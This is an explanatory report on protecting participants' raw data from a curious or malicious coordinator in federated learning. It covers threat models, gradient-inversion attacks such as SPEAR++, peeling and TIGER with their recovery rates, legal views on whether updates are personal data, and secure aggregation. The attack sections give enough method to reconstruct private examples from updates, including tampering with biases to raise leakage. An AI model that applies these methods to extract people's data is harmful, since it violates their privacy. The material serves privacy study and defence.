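# Protecting raw training data from a curious coordinator in collaborative learning

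## Who takes part in collaborative learning, and whom must they trust?

In collaborative learning, many people or organisations jointly train one machine-learning model on data they hold separately. A coordinator, usually a server, organises the training and produces the model. The participants may be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. They supply either their data in a protected form or numbers computed from it, and in return they get a better model than any of them could train alone. The privacy problem arises because every contribution passes through the coordinator.

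The meaning of "collaborative learning" varies slightly between papers. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) uses the term only for systems in which the data stay with their owners throughout. *On Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning for Internet of Things* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) also includes systems in which participants upload disguised or encrypted data.

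Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with wearable sensors. Many people contribute body signals such as motion, heart rate and breathing rate, and the coordinator trains a classifier that recognises whether a wearer is sitting, walking or climbing stairs. The wearers are happy for the coordinator to learn what stair-climbing looks like, but the same signals carry health information they never meant to share.

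A week of data from a wrist sensor could mark someone out as being at higher risk of Parkinson's disease. Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson’s disease diagnosis*, analysed recordings from 73,413 members of UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had each worn a wrist sensor for a week. Over up to ten years of follow-up, 314 of them were diagnosed with Parkinson's for the first time. Those who were within 40 months of diagnosis had averaged 4,043 steps a day, compared with 6,370 among people who stayed free of the disease, and the difference held after adjustment for age and sex. Some changes in gait appeared up to 6.8 years before diagnosis. These are differences between groups, and only about one wearer in 230 developed the disease, so a week of walking data is not enough to diagnose it.

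The work in *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations* (Xie, Xue and Wang, 2026) is even closer to the wearables example. Xie and colleagues used existing classifiers to label each 30 seconds of UK Biobank wrist recordings with an activity level or sleep stage, then estimated Parkinson's risk from how people moved between those states at different times of day. A long run of activity labels from one person is therefore sensitive too. Jiang and colleagues leave labels unprotected, reasoning that participants hand them over willingly. That seems safe enough as long as the coordinator cannot tell which labels come from the same person.

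### One round of federated learning

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The activity classifier takes a few seconds of sensor readings and returns a class such as "walking". A training example pairs some readings with the correct class, and the loss is a number measuring how wrong the model's answer is on that example. Training means searching for parameters that make the average loss small.

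The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At each of many steps, training multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameters to lower the loss slightly. Each step normally uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, because a single example gives an erratic direction.

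In federated learning the participants do this arithmetic themselves and send the result, called an update, in place of their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

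1. The coordinator selects some participants. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each participant computes an update on its own data.
4. The coordinator collects the updates and combines them, dropping stragglers once enough have arrived.
5. The coordinator applies the combined update to the model, and the next round begins.

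There are two standard versions of step 3. In FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, each participant computes one gradient over all its local examples. Write wₜ for the parameters at round t, gₖ for the gradient from participant k, nₖ for its number of examples and n for the total number across participants. If everyone takes part, the coordinator computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ

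so that participants with more data count for more. Suppose one wearer has 300 examples and another has 100, and for some parameter their gradients are 0.4 and −0.2. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the coordinator lowers that parameter by 0.025. Real updates contain a great many such numbers: two of the networks that McMahan and colleagues tested, both small by present standards, had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters.

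In FedAvg, or federated averaging, each participant takes several gradient steps before sending its model to the coordinator. The participant splits its data into batches of size B and takes a step on each batch in turn, making E passes over the data. A participant with nₖ examples therefore takes E·nₖ/B steps, so 600 examples in batches of 50, with 20 passes, give 240 steps. The coordinator then averages the models, again weighting by the amount of data. With one pass and a single batch holding all the local data, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

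Averaging separately trained networks can produce a better model if they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models for 240 steps each, on separate sets of 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original model. FedAvg always has this shared start, because every participant in a round begins from the model the coordinator has just sent out. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than FedSGD-style training, which matters because communication is the main bottleneck on phones.

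The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg also affects what the coordinator receives. Under FedSGD it gets the gradient itself, computed at parameters it already knows. Under FedAvg it can work out only the total change over many local steps, most of which started from parameters it never saw. Either kind of update can leak the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues correctly noted that an update never contains more information than the raw training data and generally contains much less, but this does not usefully limit how much can leak. They also wrote that participants must still place some trust in the server, and Avent and colleagues state that basic federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee.

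### Many phones or a few hospitals

Activity recognition from wearables is a current use of the method; *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025) is one example. A group of hospitals could train a similar classifier on their patients' recordings, and the round would look much the same. The trust relations would not. Researchers call training across huge numbers of phones or sensors "cross-device" and training across a few organisations "cross-silo". Avent and colleagues give these typical characteristics:

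| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Up to 10 billion phones or sensors | 2 to 100 organisations |
| Availability | A fraction at any one time | Almost always |
| Participation | Probably once per training task | Possibly in every round |
| Identity | The coordinator cannot address a device by name | Each organisation has a known name |
| Drop-outs | 5% or more of the devices in a round | Relatively few |

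A typical phone deployment uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The devices don't know one another and can communicate only through the coordinator, so they have to rely on it to pass along the right keys when they set up encryption. Hospitals can exchange keys directly and check who else is taking part. But a hospital that joins every round gives the coordinator a long series of updates computed on the same patients' data, while a phone may give it only one.

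Some participants have too little computing power for either arrangement. Jiang and colleagues considered small sensors for which local training requires too much computation. These sensors need a practical way to disguise their data before uploading it.

### How far the coordinator might go

A claim that a system is private means little unless it specifies what the coordinator is able and willing to do. The usual assumptions can be ordered by how much participants must trust the coordinator.

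The weakest attacker is the honest-but-curious coordinator, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn all it can from the messages it receives. This assumption can be realistic. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that it describes an attacker who cannot put new code on the server but can store and analyse everything that arrives there. It also suits a company that wants a good classifier and so has no wish to spoil the training. In the version Jiang and colleagues use, the coordinator may try to reconstruct wearers' recordings and have someone inspect them, while still following the protocol.

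A stronger threat is a coordinator who colludes with some of the participants. The colluders train honestly but pass on what they know, including any secrets the scheme has given them. If every wearer disguised their data with the same secret key, a single colluder would expose everyone. Defences differ in how many colluders they can withstand. Jiang and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring that a participant stay protected even when all the others collude. Many cryptographic protocols assume instead that some minimum share of the participants is honest.

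That assumption is only as reliable as the list of participants, which the coordinator draws up. A coordinator on the third rung invents participants, known as sybils, or fills a round with devices it has already compromised. Avent and colleagues warn that it could then control far more of a round than the number of dishonest people in the population would suggest. A wearer whose 99 fellow participants are all fake is effectively alone with the coordinator, even if every later step runs correctly. The danger is greatest with phones, because a hospital would probably notice if most of its partner hospitals were fake.

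A fully malicious coordinator may depart from the protocol in any way. It can alter the model it sends out so that participants' updates reveal more about the training data. It can also send different parameters to different participants and compare their updates, an attack that *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) includes in its threat model. Participants see only their own messages, so they may be unable to detect these attacks.

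Deployed systems have mostly aimed for weaker levels of protection. Google, Apple and Meta have all run federated learning in production. Daly and colleagues review that practice and describe noise and aggregation methods that protect participants against an honest-but-curious provider. They list strong protection against a malicious provider, with checks that users can carry out themselves, as a goal for 2025 and after.

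### What the attacker wants to know

An attacker's most direct aim is reconstruction, which means recovering training examples in readable form, such as a minute of someone's heart rate. Reconstruction from an update is called gradient inversion.

Membership inference aims more narrowly to determine whether a given example was in the training data. This may be harmless for a general activity classifier, but if a clinic trained the model only on patients with Parkinson's disease, anyone who learns that a person's recording was used also learns that the person has the disease.

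An attacker may also want to infer a property of the data unrelated to the model's task, for instance that a wearer walks unusually slowly or that many of a hospital's patients have a certain illness. The attacker can do this without recovering any training examples. Pelicioni and colleagues found their differences between groups using 17 summary measures of walking, including daily step count, without needing raw waveforms.

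The aims differ in difficulty, so a defence can block one but not another. Jiang and colleagues measure privacy by how far the coordinator's reconstruction is from the original data. This measure suits the first aim, but a reconstruction too poor to read as a heart trace might still show that the person it came from hardly moved all day.

### Hiding the inputs and limiting the output

Participants have to consider both what the coordinator sees during training and what the finished model reveals to whoever uses it. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in its *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), calls the protection of raw data during processing "input privacy" and the protection of what the system releases afterwards "output privacy". In federated learning, input privacy also has to cover the updates, since they can leak the data.

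Either protection can exist without the other. A perfectly trustworthy intermediary could collect everyone's recordings, train the classifier, delete the recordings and hand over only the model. Input privacy would be complete, yet the model might still have memorised some of its examples. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post that the same British unit wrote under its earlier name with the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks that extracted training images from image models and training text from the language model GPT-2. Protecting the training process does not prevent these attacks, because they need only the trained model.

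In the usual form of differentially private machine learning, the coordinator collects everyone's raw recordings and adds enough random noise during training that nobody can extract an individual's data from the model. Users of the model learn very little about any one wearer, but the coordinator still has all the recordings. Jiang and colleagues distinguish their own problem from this one because it trusts whoever builds the model and guards only against whoever uses it.

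Both concerns apply to the coordinator, because it also receives the output. In ordinary federated learning it sees the model after every round, so it can still have a good deal to study even if a scheme hides each individual update perfectly. NIST says in *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) that a complete system must combine both kinds of protection.

### The families of defence

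Six families of defence are in use or under study, often in combination, and each moves the participants' trust somewhere different.

- Federated learning keeps raw training data with the participants, who send updates in its place. On its own it leaves those updates open to the coordinator, and NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) accordingly counts plain FedAvg as providing no input privacy.
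- Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the coordinator only the sum of the participants' updates.
- Differential privacy is a guarantee, obtained with random noise, that an output changes little in distribution when one person's data is added or removed. In the local form each participant adds all the noise it needs, in the central form the coordinator adds it, and in the distributed form the participants add small shares that together are enough.
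- Encrypted computation comes in two main kinds. Homomorphic encryption allows the coordinator to compute on data without decrypting it, provided that somebody else holds the key and does not collude. Multiparty computation lets several parties work out a joint result without showing each other their inputs.
- Random projection disguises data before upload: each participant multiplies its readings by a secret random matrix, and the coordinator trains on the products.
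- A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Through attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of exactly which program it is running, participants can check what will happen to their data before they send it. They then have to trust the maker of the processor.

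## What can a coordinator that follows the rules learn from updates?

In plain federated learning, the coordinator sees each participant's update in readable form and knows the parameters the participant started from. An honest-but-curious coordinator can sometimes use both to recover training examples exactly, and the participants cannot detect this. How much it can recover depends mainly on the type of model, the number of examples behind the update and the number of training steps the participant took.

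### Recovering an input by division

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. In a fully connected first layer, every neuron receives the whole input. Suppose the activity classifier takes only two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the readings by weights and adds a number called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If z is positive, the neuron passes it to the next layer, and otherwise it outputs zero. Researchers call this rule ReLU. An example "activates" a neuron if it makes z positive.

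Let the loss rise at rate c as z rises. Increasing w₁ by a tiny amount δ increases z by x₁δ, which changes the loss by c·x₁·δ. The gradient for w₁ is therefore c·x₁, and likewise the gradient for w₂ is c·x₂. Increasing the bias by δ increases z by δ, so its gradient is c. An example that does not activate the neuron contributes zero to all three gradients, because small changes in z then have no effect on the output.

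The coordinator does not know c in advance, but it can cancel c by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. For example, if the readings are 0.2 and 0.5 and c = −0.3, the update contains −0.06 and −0.15 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the original readings, 0.2 and 0.5. The same method works on a photograph with thousands of pixels, since every pixel has its own weight.

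A batch makes this harder, because the participant adds up the gradients from all its examples before sending them. Suppose a second example has readings of 0.8 and 0.1 and a c of −0.1, so that it contributes −0.08, −0.01 and −0.1. The totals are then −0.14, −0.16 and −0.4, and division gives 0.35 and 0.40, a blend of three parts of the first example to one part of the second. Averaging over the batch gives the same result, because it divides all the totals by the same number. If the second example's c had been +0.2, division would have given −1.0 and 1.3, which are impossible for readings that run from 0 to 1.

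The coordinator therefore gets a clean copy only from a neuron that exactly one example in the batch activates. Such neurons do occur, even in a network whose weights are still random, because neurons respond very unevenly. Some are active for nearly every input and others only for unusual ones. If each neuron instead responded to a random half of a batch of 100, the chance of exactly one example activating a given neuron would be about 10⁻²⁸, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) calculate in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*.

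### Searching for data that would give the same update

The attacks that first drew attention to the problem did not rely on isolated examples. They searched for a batch that would have produced the update:

1. The coordinator makes up a batch of random inputs.
2. It computes the gradient of its own copy of the model on this batch.
3. It measures how far the result is from the update it received.
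4. It adjusts the made-up inputs slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats from step 2 thousands of times.

In symbols, if g is the update and g(x′) the gradient for a made-up batch x′, the coordinator looks for the x′ that minimises

D(g(x′), g) + α·R(x′)

where D is a measure of distance, R is a penalty for implausible data and α sets the weight of the penalty.

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the method developed. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, using the squared distance between the two gradients and no penalty. They could reconstruct up to eight small images accurately, but only from simple networks that did not use ReLU. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead of the distance between them, and added a penalty on large jumps between neighbouring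 pixels, which real photographs mostly lack. Their version recovered a single high-resolution photograph, or low-resolution images from batches of up to 100. Huang and colleagues estimated that using it to attack one batch of small images took about a quarter of an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

Some of this success depended on information that a coordinator need not have. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network by the mean and variance of the current batch. Geiping and colleagues assumed in their code that the coordinator received those private means and variances along with the gradient. When Huang and colleagues withheld them, the attack recovered less detail from a batch of 16 small images and produced nothing recognisable from a single large image.

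The attack also assumed that the coordinator knew the correct label of every image. Labels are easy to infer from a gradient if every image in the batch belongs to a different class. With ten classes, though, any batch of more than ten images contains repeated labels, and the methods available in 2021 could not determine how many images shared a label.

Even an unlimited search cannot always identify a batch from its gradient. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, that different batches can produce exactly the same gradient if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters. A batch of 64 colour images measuring 128 by 128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers. The larger of the two networks that McMahan and colleagues tested had about 1.7 million parameters, so a coordinator could not identify such a batch from the gradient alone.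 It would need outside knowledge, such as what faces usually look like, to choose between the candidates.

### Recovering whole batches exactly

Some newer attacks solve for the data directly. Like the division above, they use the relation between weight gradients and inputs, but they can separate examples that activate the same neurons.

The first to do this for whole batches was SPEAR, which Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2024. Put the batch in a matrix X with one example per row, and put the values of c in a matrix C with one row per neuron and one column per example. The layer's full weight gradient is then the product

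G = C·X

The coordinator sees G but not its factors, C and X, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. It can easily find one pair, L and R, that multiplies to G. The true pair is then C = L·Q and X = Q⁻¹·R, where only Q is unknown. Q is a square matrix with as many rows and columns as there are examples.

The coordinator can identify Q because ReLU leaves about half the entries of C at zero, and almost any wrong Q would produce far fewer zeros. SPEAR finds Q one column at a time. It picks rows of L at random and succeeds when some example activated none of the corresponding neurons. The chance of success roughly halves with every example added to the batch, and the running time was already prohibitive for a batch of 24.

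*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random picks with a guided search. From many random starting points, it looks for a unit-length direction q that minimises the sum of the absolute values in L·q. This favours directions that give L·q many exact zeros, and the search is fast enough for much larger batches. The attack was tested on small colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it reconstructed every batch of 65 images almost perfectly, but only 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it reconstructed every batch of 150. Wider layers leak more because they give the coordinator more equations for the same unknowns.

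Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi took a simpler route, which they call peeling. It starts with the isolated examples and uses each one it recovers to uncover others:

1. The coordinator divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient for every neuron, which gives one candidate example per neuron.
2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model with every possible label and compares the predicted bias gradients with those it received. A real example matches under its true label. A blend matches under none.
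3. It computes what each confirmed example contributed to the whole update and subtracts it.
4. It repeats the process on what is left, until no new candidate passes the test.

The two-reading case shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose another neuron responds only to the first example, so the coordinator recovers that example, (0.2, 0.5), from the neuron's update. The coordinator can then work out that the example contributed −0.06, −0.15 and −0.3 to the shared neuron. Subtracting these from the totals of −0.14, −0.16 and −0.4 leaves −0.08, −0.01 and −0.1, and dividing the first two by the third gives the second example, (0.8, 0.1). The procedure resembles the decoding of Luby transform codes, which are used to send files over unreliable networks, because each recovered piece of a message makes it possible to read further pieces.

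Peeling also avoids a known geometric limit. A neuron divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and responds only to inputs on one side, so it can isolate an example only if that example is a corner of the cloud of points formed by the batch. Diana and colleagues proved in 2025 that attacks relying on isolation alone can never recover more examples than the cloud has corners. Once peeling removes the corners, examples from the interior become corners in turn.

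The tests used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and a single round of FedSGD, so the coordinator received just one gradient. They covered seven image collections and HARUS, a table of smartphone sensor data labelled by activity, which is close to the wearables example. The coordinator changed nothing in the model. It recovered the following shares of each batch on average:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
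|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (smartphone activity) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

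Every recovered example was exact and had the correct label. The main reported recovery rate, 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 examples, applies to ImageNet. The attack was much weaker on several other datasets, and its recovery rate had dropped sharply on all of them, including ImageNet, by a batch size of 256. It would have recovered every recording from a participant with 64 activity recordings.

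When peeling stops early, it tends to have recovered the atypical examples. In one run on 256 images, it recovered 17, then 18, 13, 10 and 3, before stopping at 61 in total. The earliest were mostly darker than the rest, and they were recovered first because they activated neurons that hardly any other images did. If activity data behave the same way, a wearer with an unusual gait would be more exposed than a typical one, and gait can reveal information about a person's health.

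A coordinator willing to alter the model can learn more by choosing the biases so that the right number of examples activates each neuron. The best mix, borrowed from coding theory, has a few neurons that respond to a single example, about half that respond to two, and progressively fewer that respond to more. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases by a formula, without any sample data, and recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300. When they calibrated the biases on one batch of similar data, they recovered HARUS batches of up to 512 in full.

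### Recovering text

An attacker has an advantage with text that they lack with images, because there are only so many possible words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of d numbers called an embedding. It then multiplies these lists by matrices of weights. As with the single neuron, the gradient for each matrix is a sum of terms, each built from the numbers that represent one token.

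If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these terms cannot point in every direction. Two arrows lie in a common plane, and a third arrow chosen at random almost never lies in that plane. In the same way, the gradient from a short batch defines a small subspace that contains the batch's own tokens and almost no others. DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, checks which tokens in the vocabulary lie in the subspace. In models that read from left to right, it can then rebuild each sentence one token at a time, checking at a deeper layer whether each continuation fits.

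The check is a yes-or-no decision, so small numerical errors can make it fail. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) turned it into a search. Their attack starts from plausible random embeddings and moves each one as close as possible to the subspaces from 15 layers at once. It replaces each embedding with the nearest real token only at the end. They compared the two attacks on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a language model from Google, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The score combines the share of true tokens the attack recovered with the share of its guessed tokens that were correct, so 100% is a perfect match.

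For a single passage, DAGER scored 93.7% and TIGER 98.8%. For eight passages in one batch, they scored 85.8% and 92.2%. Adding a little random noise to the gradient reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER still scored 83.9% on eight passages. Stronger noise reduced TIGER's score to 19.4%, so noise can help, but one attack's failure is weak evidence that another will fail.

TIGER worked less well on models that read a whole passage at once, because changing any token changes the representation of all the others. On one such model, EmbeddingGemma-300M, it scored 90.8% for a single 16-token passage and 60.3% for a batch of sixteen. Longer passages came back with their tokens out of order. For a single 256-token passage, TIGER scored 64.5% for the tokens themselves but only 26.5% on a measure that also requires the right order. This may still be enough to compromise privacy, since a diagnosis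 or a name is revealing wherever it appears in the sentence.

Kalikman and colleagues assume that the coordinator receives the gradient from one step and knows how many passages the batch contains and how long each is. They average their results over ten batches per setting. As the number of tokens approaches d, the subspace grows to fill the whole space, and the coordinator can no longer use it to distinguish one token from another. This limit protects a participant who computes each gradient over a lot of text, but not one who trains on a few short messages.

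### How much of this survives realistic training?

Several research groups have concluded that gradient inversion is less dangerous than its demonstrations suggest. Du and colleagues found it constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) judged search-based attacks the most practical kind because they need no special access, but found that they perform poorly under normal training settings. Both groups concentrated on image models. When Guo and colleagues examined attacks that solve for the data directly, they considered only coordinators that tamper with the model. Du and colleagues wrote that an honest-but-curious coordinator could use such attacks to recover only a single image, from a shallow network. SPEAR++ and peeling have disproved that claim, but some of the other objections still hold.

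The most important factor is the number of local steps. Most deployments use some form of FedAvg, in which the coordinator sees only the total change over several steps. Each step after the first adds error to the coordinator's attempt to reconstruct the data. Du and colleagues ran two search-based attacks on batches of four small images. They measured the results with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For the simpler attack, the score was 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight.

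The cut-off of 0.1 is debatable. Huang and colleagues describe the images they recovered from batches of 16 as visually similar to the originals, although their average LPIPS was 0.45. Researchers can compute LPIPS in several ways, so the two sets of numbers may not be comparable. The trend with more steps is clear in any case, and Du and colleagues point out that a participant with thousands of examples would take far more than eight steps.

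Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) report a similar result in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, where they trained a chest X-ray classifier across nine simulated hospitals. Eight of the hospitals each held between 8 and 512 training images, in batches of four or eight, and the ninth held a single image. The attacker was given more information than a real one might have, including each hospital's normalisation statistics and an average X-ray to start from. Only the hospital with one image leaked it. For the others, the reconstructions were no closer to the real images than the average X-ray was. This was true even of the hospitals with eight images, which took only one or two training steps per round.

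*SPEAR++* overcomes some of this protection. In one test, participants with 20 images made three passes over them in batches of five, which is 12 local steps, and the attack succeeded for 75% of participants. In another, participants with 150 images took 75 steps on a network with 4,000 neurons per layer, and the attack succeeded for 92%. Very good but imperfect reconstructions counted as successes in these tests, whereas the FedSGD tests required nearly exact copies. The attack still needs at least as many neurons in the layer as the participant has examples, so it would not work against a hospital with 5,000 recordings on the networks in these tests. Peeling does not yet work with FedAvg, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave that to future work.

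Batch size gives less protection than it once seemed to. In 2021 Huang and colleagues warned that batches smaller than 32 were unsafe, and Du and colleagues found that search-based attacks struggled above about 30 images or 64 by 64 pixels. Exact attacks have raised the unsafe batch size to between 100 and 150 for suitable networks. Because they solve for the pixels, they also avoid the loss of detail seen in search-based attacks. In Du and colleagues' tests, the search-based attacks could reproduce the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and they lost text and numbers completely.

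The evidence on when a model leaks most is contradictory. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found a serious risk only in the early rounds. For one network, they recovered nothing useful after about round 15. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found clearer reconstructions late in training, possibly because they used normalisation statistics and a network already trained on millions of photographs. When they started from scratch, the reconstructions were less recognisable. Many of the late images also looked like convincing X-rays without resembling any particular patient's, so greater clarity did not always mean a greater leak. It is unknown how peeling's success changes during training, because the passive tests used only networks with random weights, as in the first round of training from scratch. The text attacks work on fully trained language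 models, so participants who fine-tune one together cannot assume that late-stage updates are safe.

The type of model may matter more than any of this. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. Each weight's gradient therefore mixes contributions from many positions, and dividing it by the bias gradient no longer recovers the image. Peeling has not been extended to such networks, and SPEAR++ can recover only intermediate values from a fully connected layer deeper in the network. Models for tabular data often begin with a fully connected layer, so a classifier for step counts or blood tests could be more exposed than one for X-rays, even though most of the research has been about images.

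Compression is the last main obstacle for the coordinator. Participants often shorten the numbers in an update to save bandwidth. Du and colleagues found that keeping only two bits per number defeated the search-based attacks and lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points in one of their tests. Setting small gradients to zero worked less well. Huang and colleagues could still recognise images after participants had zeroed 90% of the gradients, and zeroing 99.9% cut the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%.

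Rounding affects the newer attacks differently. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's test for genuine examples depends on close agreement, and they computed everything with 64-bit numbers, whereas ordinary training uses 32 bits or fewer. With 16-bit gradients, TIGER's score on batches of four passages fell from 99.1% to 94.5%, while DAGER's again dropped to zero.

On present evidence, a coordinator that follows the rules is unlikely to be able to reconstruct a hospital's images if the hospital trains a convolutional network on thousands of them, with many local steps per round. A participant who sends one gradient from a few dozen examples should assume that the coordinator can reconstruct them if the model is a language model or begins with a fully connected layer. Many real cases fall between these two. Even the safer settings are safe only against known attacks, and the number of examples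 that attacks can recover exactly rose from about 25 to well over 100 in two years.

An update can also reveal private information when no example can be recovered from it. Du and colleagues note that attackers can work out which classes a participant's data contain and how many examples belong to each, even from updates that cover several batches. If the classes are "Parkinson's" and "healthy", an attacker could learn how many of a clinic's patients have the disease, or whether the owner of a particular phone has it.

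### Are updates personal data?

This uncertainty matters legally because European data protection law applies to sending an update if it is personal data, but not if it is anonymous. When the law applies, the participants and the coordinator need a lawful basis for the transfer and have to protect the update.

The AEPD (2025), Spain's data protection authority, wrote a paper on federated learning with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two authorities welcome the method because it reduces how much data is exchanged. But they warn that an attacker could infer sensitive information from gradients or weights, and they advise against assuming that either the exchanged data or the finished model is anonymous. Whoever runs the system has to carry out a technical and legal analysis of what its updates could reveal, since the authorities do not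 declare every update to be personal data. This case-by-case rule seems right because what an update reveals depends heavily on the model, the batch and the number of local steps, though the analysis would be difficult for a small clinic.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives similar advice in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's guest post *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It tells organisations to consider what an attacker could learn from gradients, from changes in the model over time and from a single participant's update. They should also apply a "motivated intruder" test by assessing whether someone determined to identify people in the data could do so with the means available. If they find a risk that updates expose identifiable people, the regulator says they should combine federated learning with other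 privacy technologies.

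## How can the coordinator be shown only the sum of the updates?

In federated learning, the coordinator needs only the weighted average of the participants' updates. If each participant multiplies its update by its number of examples, that average is the sum of the multiplied updates divided by the total number of examples. Secure aggregation gives the coordinator these two sums and hides the individual values. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the protocol that most later work builds on. They wanted it to run on phones, so every message had to pass through the coordinator and the protocol had to keep working when participants dropped out.

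### Masks that cancel

The protocol hides each number by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the total. The arithmetic is modular. Working modulo 100, for example, means adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99, so 221 becomes 21 and −126 becomes 74.

Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random mask: 30 for participants 1 and 2, 55 for participants 1 and 3, and 80 for participants 2 and 3. In each pair, the participant with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

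- Participant 1 sends 5 + 30 + 55 = 90.
- Participant 2 sends 7 − 30 + 80 = 57.
- Participant 3 sends 9 − 55 − 80 = −126, which becomes 74.

The coordinator adds 90, 57 and 74 to get 221, which reduces to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once.

On its own, the message 90 reveals nothing about participant 1's number, because every message from 0 to 99 was equally likely whatever that number was. Bonawitz and colleagues show that all the messages together look like random numbers with the right total, so they reveal only the sum. If participant 2 colludes and reveals the mask of 30, the mask of 55 still protects participant 1. If participants 2 and 3 both collude, they can work out participant 1's number by subtracting their own numbers from the sum, and no aggregation protocol can prevent that.

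A real update is a long list of fractions. Participants round these to whole numbers and choose a modulus large enough that the true sum cannot wrap around. They also need a fresh mask for every number in the list. Sending millions of masks between every pair would be far too slow, so each pair agrees on a short random seed, and both participants use a pseudorandom generator to expand it into the same list of masks. They agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each participant publishes one key and keeps another private, and any two participants can compute the same secret seed by each combining their private key with the other's public key. The coordinator passes the public keys along but cannot work out the seed from them.

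### Why one mask is not enough

The masks cancel only if everyone sends a message. If participant 3 drops out after agreeing on its masks, the coordinator has only 90 and 57, which add up to 47 instead of 12. The excess of 35 comes from the masks 55 and 80, which participant 3 was supposed to subtract. The coordinator could ask the other two for these masks, but they might also drop out before replying, and it would then have to ask for their masks too.

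Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any t of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. For t = 2, the shares are points on a straight line. To share the secret 42, a participant picks a random slope, say 17, and hands out the heights of the line at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Anyone with the first two can see that the line rises by 17 per step and follow it back to 42 at position 0. Someone with only the 59 can't narrow down the secret, because a line through that point could have any height at position 0. Larger thresholds use curves that take more points to determine, and the real calculations are done modulo a large prime.

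Before sending its update, each participant shares its private masking key among all the others in this way. If a participant then drops out, any t of those remaining can give the coordinator enough shares to rebuild the missing participant's key and use it to recompute the leftover masks.

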